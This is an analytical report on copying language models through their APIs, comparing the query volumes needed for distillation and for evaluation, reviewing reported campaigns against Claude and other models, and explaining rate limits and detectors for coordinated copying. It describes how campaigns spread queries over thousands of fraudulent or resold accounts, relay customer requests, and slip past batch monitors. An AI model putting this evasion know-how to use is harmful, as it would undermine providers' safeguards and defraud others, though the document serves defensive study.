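and the covariance is positive if the models tend to find the same questions hard. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, contribute almost nothing to V. If the models score 71% and 69% and disagree on only 10% of the questions, V is about 0.10 and the evaluator needs about 1,950 questions.

Repeating each question helps too, because a model may answer it correctly one time and wrongly the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this randomness usually matters more than the choice of questions. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Using the extra queries on new questions instead would reduce it to about 4.2 points, but someone would have to write those questions.

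Related questions give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each asked in several languages. Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in a score, 1.88 times as large. An evaluator would need about 3.5 times as many questions of this kind to get the precision calculated by treating them as unrelated.

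Many published comparisons of models use too few questions to support the differences they report. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

### Copying a small model exactly

For the simplest models, there is an exact formula for the number of queries needed to copy them. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied services that sold predictions from small models. One common type was logistic regression, which turns d inputs, such as a person's age and income, into a probability, such as the chance that the person will repay a loan:

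f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here w is a list of d weights, one for each input, and β is a constant. A customer who receives the exact probability can rearrange this:

ln( f / (1 − f) ) = w·x + β

Every answer is then a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 answers are enough if the inputs are chosen so that no equation follows from the others. When d = 2, the query (0, 0) gives β, (1, 0) gives w₁ + β, and (0, 1) gives w₂ + β. On the models the team tested, the attack took 41 queries on average and at most 113. At Google's prices at the time, it would have cost less than ten cents.

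The formula didn't work for even a small neural network. The equations for a network with 2,225 unknown parameters weren't linear, and the team couldn't tell in advance how many queries it would need. With 2,225 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 97 to 99% of inputs, depending on how the team chose the test inputs. With 11,125 queries, it agreed on more than 99.9%. If the service returned only its decision, without a probability, the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

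### Copying a skill from a large model

A large language model has billions of parameters, and its API usually returns text instead of exact numbers. But a distiller only needs enough examples to improve some skill in an already capable model. The number of examples depends on what the starting model has already learned, how narrow the skill is and how good the examples are, and no known formula combines these factors.

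In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed how small the number can be. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, sent each to a Google Gemini model that showed its reasoning, and stored the question, reasoning and answer. After removing faulty entries, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Training one of the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

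On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model's score rose from 84.0% to 92.6%. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, it rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the team made the model keep reasoning after it tried to stop. Gemini scored 60.0%. The AIME results are less reliable than the MATH500 result because AIME has only 30 problems. The scores correspond to 8, 15, 17 and 18 correct answers, and the gap between the copy and Gemini could easily be due to chance.

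The team sent 59,029 queries to get the 1,000 examples it used for training. Many of those queries turned out to be unnecessary. A model trained on 1,000 examples picked at random, which would have taken little more than 1,000 queries, still scored 90.6% on MATH500, though only 36.7% on AIME. Training on the whole collection gave no clear improvement over the selected 1,000. The examples didn't all need to be correct, either. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the selected answers right, and the team kept the wrong ones because it wanted to capture the reasoning process.

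The base model was already good at mathematics, scoring 84.0% on MATH500. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that it learned to reason from the trillions of tokens in its original training, and that the 1,000 examples only activated this ability. They also gave the base model up to 64 attempts at each problem and took its most common answer, but it still scored below the trained model. The training therefore made a difference, but this test doesn't settle how much of the skill was new. A model that finds the right answer in 5 of 64 attempts can solve the problem, even though a vote among its answers will usually miss it.

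The model's higher score with longer reasoning is weaker evidence that it learned something from Gemini. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same pattern in models that had not been distilled and attributed it mainly to cutting the reasoning short at the lower settings.

An earlier study had much less success despite using much more data. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations on many subjects. Human raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the copy's scores on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving stayed flat or fell. The copies had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and frequent use of lists, and raters who didn't check the facts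 missed the errors.

Narrow copying worked much better in the same study. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before imitation training. It scored 15 after training on the broad conversations and 27 after training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs like those in the test. ChatGPT scored 31. Using a bigger base model also helped more than adding conversations.

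These results are fairly consistent. In both studies, the gains came from examples of a narrow kind of task, and both teams concluded that a modest amount of training mostly brings out what the base model already has. Qwen in 2025 had far more ability to bring out than the models of 2023. Gudibande and colleagues also acknowledged that better data collection might change their conclusion, and s1's reasoning traces were one such improvement. Base models have improved again since, which should reduce the number of examples needed for skills they partly have, but it's less clear that this helps with knowledge they lack.

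### Copying and evaluation need similar volumes

Large public evaluations use far more queries than either of these copying experiments. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, tested models on many kinds of task and measured properties such as accuracy and toxicity. It reports using 851,178 queries and 610 million tokens for one model, OPT 175B.

Newer evaluations often test agents, models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts at such tasks with nine models for about $40,000. The attempts used 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 each. The median cost of running a single agent through eight of the benchmarks is about $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).

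The table shows how long each task would take under the two rate limits used above.

| Purpose | Queries to one model | At 50 a minute | At 500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an average logistic regression (Tramèr and colleagues) | 41 | under a minute | under a day |
| Collect 1,000 random reasoning examples (as in Muennighoff and colleagues) | about 1,000 | 20 minutes | 2 days |
| Detect a 2-point difference, same questions, 10% disagreement | 1,950 | 39 minutes | 4 days |
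| Detect a 2-point difference, different questions | 8,240 | 2.7 hours | 16 days |
| Ask 120 questions 80 times each | 9,600 | 3.2 hours | 19 days |
| Exclude a 1-in-10,000 failure | 30,000 | 10 hours | 60 days |
| Collect all of s1's examples | 59,029 | 20 hours | 118 days |
| Run HELM on OPT 175B | 851,178 | 12 days | 4.7 years |

The number of queries is only a rough guide to how many tokens a task uses, since a single query can use anything from a few tokens to many thousands. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found almost no relation between the number of questions and the number of tokens across the benchmarks in one version of HELM. Ranking these tasks by tokens instead of queries would therefore give a different order, and a token limit would be harder on anyone who collects long reasoning, whether to copy a model or to test it.

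Some copying therefore takes fewer queries than a careful evaluation. With a cap of 500 queries a day, a distiller could collect 1,000 examples in two days, while an evaluator would need two months to rule out a failure that occurs once in 10,000 queries. The evaluator must also start again whenever the provider releases a new model, but a distiller can keep using the old examples or pass them on. The s1 team published theirs, so anyone can now train on them without querying Gemini.

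Copying a model's abilities broadly would take much more data, and the campaigns that Anthropic attributes to its rivals were far larger than these experiments. A provider may be able to detect campaigns of that size by their query volume. But a query cap low enough to prevent narrow copying into a strong base model would already be too low for most serious evaluation.

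## Do rate limits stop large-scale copying?

A rate limit slows down one account, but the copying campaigns that providers describe used hundreds or thousands of accounts. In one campaign, each account averaged about six requests a day, and a cap strict enough to stop that would stop ordinary customers too. Limits still make copying slower and more expensive. They also force distillers to run many accounts, which gives the provider more to trace.

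### How a rate limit works

A common way to enforce a rate limit is an algorithm called the token bucket. Its tokens have nothing to do with tokens of text, so it is clearer to call them credits. Each account has a bucket that holds at most B credits and gains r credits a minute. A request uses up one credit. If the bucket is empty, the provider refuses the request and the customer's program has to try again later. A bucket that holds c credits and then sits idle for t minutes will hold

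min(B, c + rt)

Suppose B is 50 and r is 50 a minute, so that a new credit arrives every 1.2 seconds. The firm that wants to test a model on school mathematics starts its program with a full bucket:

- At 12:00:00 the program sends 60 requests at once. The first 50 use all the credits, and the provider refuses the other 10.
- At 12:00:06 the bucket has gained five credits. The program resends the 10 requests and five get through.
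- At 12:00:12 another five credits have arrived, and the last five requests get through.
- The program then pauses. By 12:01:12 the bucket is full again, and a longer pause adds nothing.

An account can send at most B + rT requests in T minutes, which comes to 3,050 in an hour and about 72,000 in a day. The firm could send all 1,300 of its questions in 25 minutes. The refill rate r sets the long-run average, and the size B sets the largest possible burst. With B = 1 and the same r, the second of two simultaneous requests would exceed the limit, but the daily maximum would hardly change. A simpler system that counts requests and resets the count at the start of each minute would let a customer send 50 at 12:00:59 and another 50 a second later.

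Providers can apply several limits at once, and a request has to pass all of them. Suppose the same account may also use 100,000 tokens a minute. HELM's 851,178 queries to one model contained 610 million tokens. They would take 12 days under the request limit alone and four under the token limit alone, so they would take 12 days under both. Tests of agents use far more text per task. The 2.5 billion tokens in Kapoor and colleagues' agent tests would take 17 days under the token limit alone.

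Spending caps can be tighter than either. If a new customer may spend $100 a month and an average exchange (one request and its answer) costs two cents, the customer reaches the cap after 5,000 exchanges, which takes less than two hours at 50 a minute. Anthropic sets monthly spending caps of this kind.

Providers set rate limits mostly for reasons other than copying. The limits share out a provider's processors so that a huge burst of requests from one customer doesn't make everyone else wait. Spending caps protect customers from a faulty program that runs all night, and they protect the provider from customers who never pay. Limits also slow down people who try to get past a safeguard by repeating a request hundreds of times. Available capacity seems to strongly affect how high the limits are set, since Anthropic announced higher usage limits for Claude together with a computing deal with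 SpaceX.

Protecting a provider's capacity and preventing copying require different limits. The load on the provider's machines depends on how many requests arrive at once, while a distiller's progress depends on how many answers it has collected in total. Under a limit of 50 requests a minute, one account could collect a million answers in two weeks.

### The campaigns that providers report

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share was small, but some of it was more useful than ordinary answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a developer can use such grades to train another model to give better answers.

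Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports much larger numbers. The company attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. At its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that in the letter Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so the counts can't be added together.

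Anthropic says that Moonshot took requests customers had sent to its own model, Kimi, passed them to Claude, and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and used them for training, and it puts the company's total between May and July at over 23 million exchanges.

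Anthropic says that DeepSeek also relayed its customers' requests, and counts over 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It attributes over 3.4 million in 17 days to Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and over 400,000 in 20 days to Xiaomi. These totals are larger than the number of answers the laboratories copied. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to have Claude tidy up reasoning it had already collected.

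A relay is hard to recognise from the content of its requests, because real customers wrote them for real work. One engineer who thought he was using Kimi to build an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company sent Claude the company's code and working passwords.

Some copiers don't need to query the model themselves. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from services that sit between users and the model. A rate limit on SenseTime would not have prevented this. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company to collect conversations. Its evidence is that the service has no obvious link to MiniMax and sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, leaving out MiniMax's own. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than what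 Anthropic describes for some of the other cases.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of over 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It doesn't say who ran the campaign or how many accounts they used. At 50 requests a minute, one account could have sent 100,000 prompts in about 33 hours, so a campaign of this size might not need many accounts. Google also attributes extraction attempts to private companies and researchers worldwide, so the practice isn't confined to a few Chinese laboratories.

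### What the US government alleges

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum on what Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) calls adversarial distillation. The memo blames foreign entities, mostly in China, which it claims use "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" (ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign' to Distill AI*). Departments were to share intelligence with American developers, help them improve their defences and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web notes that the memo was a non-binding policy statement and came with no sanctions.

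Kratsios also argued that, as detection improves, companies that depend on distillation should have little confidence in the models they produce, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. This is plausible for a company that needs new answers for every new model, but better detection won't remove what an existing model has already learned.

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, Chow reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). He said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation but that the covert, large-scale kind is unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

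The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have used billions of tokens across millions of exchanges with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They also say that Moonshot alone distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, and that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

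The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), but they do not say that Beijing runs them. CyberScoop reports that political leaders tacitly encourage the practice without directing it.

Anthropic's published account doesn't confirm the part of the charge about Fable 5. Its September report names Opus when describing Moonshot's campaign. The attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The government may have information that Anthropic did not publish.

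### How Anthropic identified the companies

Anthropic says it identified who was behind the February campaigns from IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure the accounts used. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers at the laboratory. The metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff there.

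Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company trying to copy the best available model would do this, but any keen customer might switch just as fast. Request metadata that names a laboratory's employee is much stronger evidence. Anthropic described that metadata in February without reproducing it, so readers cannot check the match themselves.

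Shared accounts make attribution harder. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved to a second group, and some accounts in that group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February Anthropic described a reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. An account in such a network doesn't identify its user, so Anthropic has to decide which requests belong to which laboratory. It expresses high confidence in its attributions but gives no margin of error for its counts of exchanges. Sorting errors could change those counts a great deal even if Anthropic has named the right companies.

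### The accusers' interests and the replies

Anthropic gains if governments and customers believe the accusations. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, which carries a Bloomberg report, notes that distillation could let rivals undercut Anthropic on price as it prepares to go public. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to penalise the laboratories and close loopholes that give them access to advanced American chips. Anthropic also faces copying claims, including a lawsuit from music publishers over training Claude on song lyrics without a licence. It argues that this training was fair use.

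The US government also has an interest, since it wants to stay ahead of China in AI. The accusations could still be true, but they deserve the least trust on points that depend on the accuser's own judgement, such as which requests count as distillation and how much the copying helped.

Anthropic makes the strongest claim about how much the copying helped. In February it wrote that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and it used this claim to defend limits on chip exports. The number of exchanges can't establish the claim, because it doesn't by itself determine how much a model gains from the answers. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, which makes it plausible that the data helped. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without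 the collected answers, but only the laboratories could do that with their own models.

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request that reached them outside business hours. Alibaba had not answered the state-owned Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The expert they quote against Anthropic, Tian Feng, used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

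The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. In July, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, the Ministry of Commerce cited the close release dates of Chinese and American models as a sign that Chinese companies don't rely on copying. Close release dates are weak evidence either way, though, because a company that collects answers as soon as a rival's model appears could also follow it quickly.

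China's Commerce Ministry responded to the joint advisory a day after it came out. It said that the allegations have no basis in evidence or law, and that the US is using its security agencies to protect private companies, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, and said that American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models extensively. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies, as Chen and Li (2026) also report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

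Both governments agree that distillation is often legitimate, so calling it normal doesn't answer the charge of fraud. Training on one of the many Chinese models with open weights is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names with a company that refuses to sell to you. The ministry responds more directly in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* by objecting to the refusal itself. It says that some American companies abuse their market position by putting overly broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements, and that the accusations serve to justify those terms. If the restrictions are unfair, evading them looks less like theft, but that would not excuse the stolen credit cards and keys that Anthropic describes.

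### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's counts come from its own records of private conversations, so outsiders can't reproduce them. The advisory gives them some support, since five of its six companies also appear in Anthropic's reports and it covers four American developers. But Anthropic says it passes technical evidence to the authorities, and the government promised in April to share intelligence with the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also agreed to exchange information about distillation, according to Music Business Worldwide. The organisations making the same accusation may therefore be relying partly on the same evidence. The agencies' figures of "billions of tokens" and "millions of exchanges" are too vague to confirm any particular count.

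An independent study of shadow APIs by Zhang and colleagues supports the claim that a market in resold access exists, but it does not support any claim about which laboratories use that market.

Outsiders could test the claim about relaying more directly than the others. If Moonshot sent Kimi's customers answers from Claude, the fingerprinting methods that expose sellers who swap models could detect it. The test would need answers collected while the relaying was happening, and a few test questions could easily miss it if Moonshot relayed only some requests. A match could also mean that Moonshot had trained Kimi so closely on Claude that the two models answer alike.

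### How many requests each account sent

The table shows a rough daily average for each account, found from the reported figures by dividing the number of exchanges by the number of accounts and the number of days.

| Campaign, as Anthropic reports it | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's relay | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
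| Alibaba, June letter | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |

Even the 860 requests on Alibaba's busiest day average only 0.6 a minute. An account limited to 50 a minute could send over 80 times as many.

The averages probably understate how busy an account was while it was in use, because they treat every account as open for the whole period. If each of Moonshot's accounts lasted only two days before Anthropic closed it or Moonshot stopped using it, the average would rise from six requests a day to 28. Some accounts may also have sent thousands of requests while others sat idle. A cap would limit those busy accounts, but the operator could spread the requests more evenly across its existing accounts.

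The number of accounts that a distiller needs is

k = N / (L × T)

where N is the number of exchanges it wants, L is the daily cap on each account and T is the number of days it is willing to wait. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges over the 92 days from May to July come to about 1.6 million a day. The next table shows how many accounts this would take under different caps, next to the time that an evaluator with one account would need to collect 30,000 answers, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

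| Daily cap per account | Accounts needed for 151 million exchanges in 92 days | Time for one account to collect 30,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 72,000 (50 a minute) | 23 | 10 hours |
| 500 | about 3,300 | 60 days |
| 50 | about 33,000 | 1.6 years |
| 5 | about 330,000 | 16 years |

A cap of 500 a day would hardly have hindered Alibaba, whose first group alone contained nearly 5,000 accounts. A cap of 50 would have required about a third more accounts than were listed in the June letter, all staying open for three months. With a cap of five, a campaign of this size would need more than ten times as many accounts as the largest network Anthropic has described.

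So a very low cap could prevent copying on Alibaba's scale, but nobody could sell a useful product under it. Five messages are not enough for a long conversation, and a program that uses the model to fix software may send dozens of requests for a single bug. The firm that wanted to check its invoices would need 26 days to run its test with ten accounts, and most of a year with one.

Even then, smaller campaigns would continue. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts could still collect 26,900 answers a day with five requests each, far more than the 1,000 that Muennighoff and colleagues used to train their mathematics model.

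### What limits achieve, and who pays for them

Limits still make copying more expensive, because a distiller can't do everything through one account with one payment method and one plausible identity. Distillers who need thousands of accounts have to pay resellers or maintain a network, and replace accounts as the provider closes them. Anthropic says the resellers use stolen cards and the stolen keys of legitimate customers, so some of this cost falls on other people.

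Delay helps the provider because models go out of date. A laboratory that needs six months instead of one to collect answers may be learning from a model that the provider has already replaced. But the delay lasts only while the distiller is short of accounts, and Anthropic says that Alibaba moved quickly to its second group of accounts after the first was banned.

The need for many accounts probably helps providers most, since every account has to be registered, paid for and connected from somewhere. Suppose each one has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake that points to its real owner. The chance that at least one of 5,380 accounts contains such a mistake is

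1 − 0.999⁵³⁸⁰ ≈ 99.5%

The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. In practice the same people set up many accounts in the same way, so they may make no mistakes or repeat one across hundreds of accounts. One exposed account also reveals the others only if something connects them, as shared payment methods and synchronised timing did in DeepSeek's case. Limits help only if the provider looks for such connections, because a cap alone would have let all of this traffic through.

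The clearest case Anthropic reports of a distiller giving up involved safeguards rather than rate limits. Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because the model's safeguards kept spoiling the attempt. Its staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, which they considered less well protected. If only one provider imposes a rate limit, distillers could likewise move elsewhere.

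An honest evaluator has none of these workarounds. A university group that registers once, under its own name, gets one allowance, so if the provider halves the cap, the group's test takes twice as long. A distiller can respond to the same cut by doubling its number of accounts or using its existing ones more fully. The evaluator can ask for a higher cap, but the provider has to agree, and it may not like what the evaluator plans to publish. Any extra accounts the evaluator opened to get round the limit would share an address, a payment method and a set of questions, much like the accounts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek.

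## Can a provider tell an evaluator from someone copying the model?

A provider usually can't distinguish an evaluator from someone copying the model by their queries alone. Software can detect that a group of accounts has started asking about an unusual subject, but the accounts could belong to a customer testing the model's mathematics or a rival copying the model. To find out which, the provider needs to know who owns the accounts and may have to ask the owners what they are doing.

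When payment methods and addresses don't link a distiller's accounts, the provider still has the text of every query. A single query doesn't reveal whether its sender is a distiller, so detectors examine many queries together.

### How a monitor looks for copying

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the approach that later detectors build on. It studied small models that classify images such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. Someone copying such a model often has few real images, so they use a program to make more by altering the ones they have. PRADA measures the distance between each new image and the most similar earlier one from the same client. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary clients, but a copier's distances cluster at a few values because the program controls how far each new image is from the old ones. Once a client has sent 100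 queries, PRADA starts checking how well the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

On the digit model, this method caught two kinds of copying within 140 queries and a slower kind after 5,560, with no false alarms among simulated ordinary clients. On the traffic-sign model, one setting raised no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. A stricter setting caught all four but raised many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. The car's images, like a copier's queries, are unusually close together.

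For a language model, the provider can compare queries by meaning, in three steps:

1. It turns each query into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. A program called a sentence encoder does this, and it gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. A question about the price of apples lands close to one about the price of pencils and a long way from a request for a wedding speech.
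2. It takes a batch of recent queries and measures how much the batch as a whole differs from past ordinary traffic.
3. It compares ordinary batches with one another in the same way, to learn how much they differ by chance. It sets the alarm threshold above nearly all of those differences.

The third step needs no examples of copying. This is convenient, because a provider rarely knows what the next campaign will look like.

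### Comparing whole batches

For the second step, Liu's team used a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It asks whether queries in the new batch resemble each other more than they resemble past traffic. Write x and x′ for two different queries in the new batch, y and y′ for two past ones, and k for a similarity score between 0 and 1. Then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

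The similarity score depends on the distance between the two vectors:

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2h² )

where h sets how close two queries must be to count as similar. The team averaged over several values of h so that the result would not depend on one choice.

A simplified example shows how the formula works. Suppose k is 1 for two queries on the same subject and 0 otherwise. Half of past traffic is about mathematics and half about cooking, so two past queries picked at random share a subject half the time. If the new batch is all mathematics,

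MMD² = 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5

and if it has the usual mix,

MMD² = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0

Suppose that 5% of the batch comes from someone who asks only about mathematics, and the rest is ordinary. MMD² shrinks with the square of that share, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.00125, a factor of 400. A campaign that makes up a small part of a batch is therefore very hard to detect.

Liu's team ran 14 tests, each pairing a source of copying queries with a source of ordinary ones. The copying queries included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text from Wikipedia. With 1,500 queries per batch, the detector flagged 0.3% of ordinary batches and every batch made up entirely of copying queries. It caught 93.7% of batches when copying queries made up 10% of them, and 59% when they made up 5%. In a separate check of batch size on five of the pairs, the detector caught 74.4% of batches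 with a 5% share when they held 1,500 queries, and 1.2% when they held 100.

The false-alarm rate was probably below 5%. The team had set the threshold so that 95% of single comparisons between ordinary batches fell below it, but they scored each new batch by averaging 20 comparisons, and averages vary less than single comparisons.

Other methods did worse overall. One caught 70.5% of batches at the 5% share, but it also flagged 14.2% of ordinary batches, which is more than investigators can keep up with in heavy traffic. The original version of PRADA, applied to text instead of images, performed about as well as chance, raising alarms for 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of copiers.

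The detector did well at telling copying queries from ordinary ones, but the experiment didn't include anyone like the invoice firm. In most of the pairs, the ordinary queries came from standard research datasets, including film reviews, news articles and questions about short passages. The 0.3% is the share of batches of ordinary queries that the detector flagged, so it doesn't measure how often the detector would flag a customer who sends a mathematics test amid everyday chat.

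### A test on real chat logs

Khilar did include evaluators. The data came from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and Khilar treated each internet address as an account. Khilar designed the monitor using a log of about a million messages, with 24 of its weeks as test weeks. Repeatedly changing a design after seeing results on the same weeks makes the monitor look better than it is, so Khilar fixed the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, that had not been used in designing it.

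In each test week, Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with 50 from a copying campaign. The campaign accounts sent about 1,640 prompts in total, mostly from a set of machine-generated mathematics problems. That is about 33 per account, similar to ordinary users that week, so none stood out by volume. Monitors that looked at one account at a time caught at most 1% of these campaigns.

Khilar's own monitor looks for accounts that change together. It summarises the subjects each account asks about and compares the summary with the previous four weeks of traffic. It then searches for a group of accounts that differ from that traffic in the same direction, and scores the group. The alarm threshold comes from the scores of the most unusual groups in past weeks.

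The study compared three versions. The two-scale test gives a high score to a group that concentrates on a broad subject without sending many near-identical messages. Hollowed selection groups accounts that lean towards the same subject, ignoring how strongly each one leans, so that one student who asks only about chemistry doesn't dominate the search. Multi-outlier selection scores up to 20 candidate groups and keeps the highest score.

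Khilar also added harmless groups that ran the GSM8K test set, as the invoice firm did, from three or ten accounts. During the 24 development weeks, these groups triggered the two-scale test 79 to 80% of the time, as often as distillation did. The table shows the results for the 17 untouched weeks.

| Detector | Alarms with nothing added | Plain copying campaign, 50 accounts | GSM8K test, 10 accounts | GSM8K test, 3 accounts |
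|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scale test | 1.8% | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Hollowed selection | 1.9% | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Multi-outlier selection | 1.9% | 97% | 97% | 93% |

With ten accounts, the figures for testing and copying are almost identical. Only hollowed selection treated the three-account test differently, because it detects many accounts leaning the same way and three are too few. That would help an evaluator who uses few accounts, whether or not the evaluator is honest.

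In Khilar's experiments, the two-scale test detected any coordinated group that asked about a subject ordinary users rarely raise. Khilar had expected it to pick up something specific to distillation, because machine-generated training sets tend to stay on one subject without repeating themselves, whereas groups of ordinary users often send near-copies of the same message. But campaigns that used GSM8K's human-written questions set off the alarm 94% of the time, compared with 79% for machine-generated ones, and adding rephrased or repeated questions made little difference. Groups that ran MMLU, a test covering many subjects, set off the alarm in only 2 to 7% of weeks. An evaluator measuring one skill in depth is therefore much more likely to trigger an alarm than one who asks a few questions on each of many subjects.

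### Why the same method raised more false alarms

Khilar also ran the MMD method on the development weeks, where it raised false alarms 11.6% of the time, compared with the 0.3% Liu's team had reported. Khilar's rate was higher even though Khilar was aiming for 1% and Liu's threshold nominally allowed 5%. The two versions of the method differed slightly, but the gap is probably due mainly to how each study chose its ordinary traffic.

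Liu's team set the threshold on a random 80% of each pool of ordinary queries and tested it on the other 20%, so the two parts contained the same subjects in nearly the same proportions. Khilar set thresholds on earlier weeks and applied them to later ones, as a provider would have to.

Suppose 200 pupils ask about the same chemistry worksheet in one week. If the provider draws batches from a shuffled year of queries, each batch gets a few worksheet questions and none looks odd. If it checks queries week by week, all 200 fall in the same batch, which may set off the alarm. The topics people ask about also change over the months. When Khilar set thresholds on early weeks and never updated them, they produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of 1%. Liu's team acknowledges this problem and recommends recalibrating regularly.

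MMD was still useful for ranking weeks by how suspicious they looked. When Khilar chose thresholds with hindsight, so that each method raised false alarms exactly 1% of the time, MMD caught 58% of the mathematics campaigns and the two-scale test caught 80%. But a provider has to choose next week's threshold before seeing next week's traffic.

### How far the results carry over

Khilar's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher. The code is public, as are 184 predictions that Khilar wrote down before running the experiments, 74 of which were wrong. This makes the work easier to trust, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on a provider's own logs.

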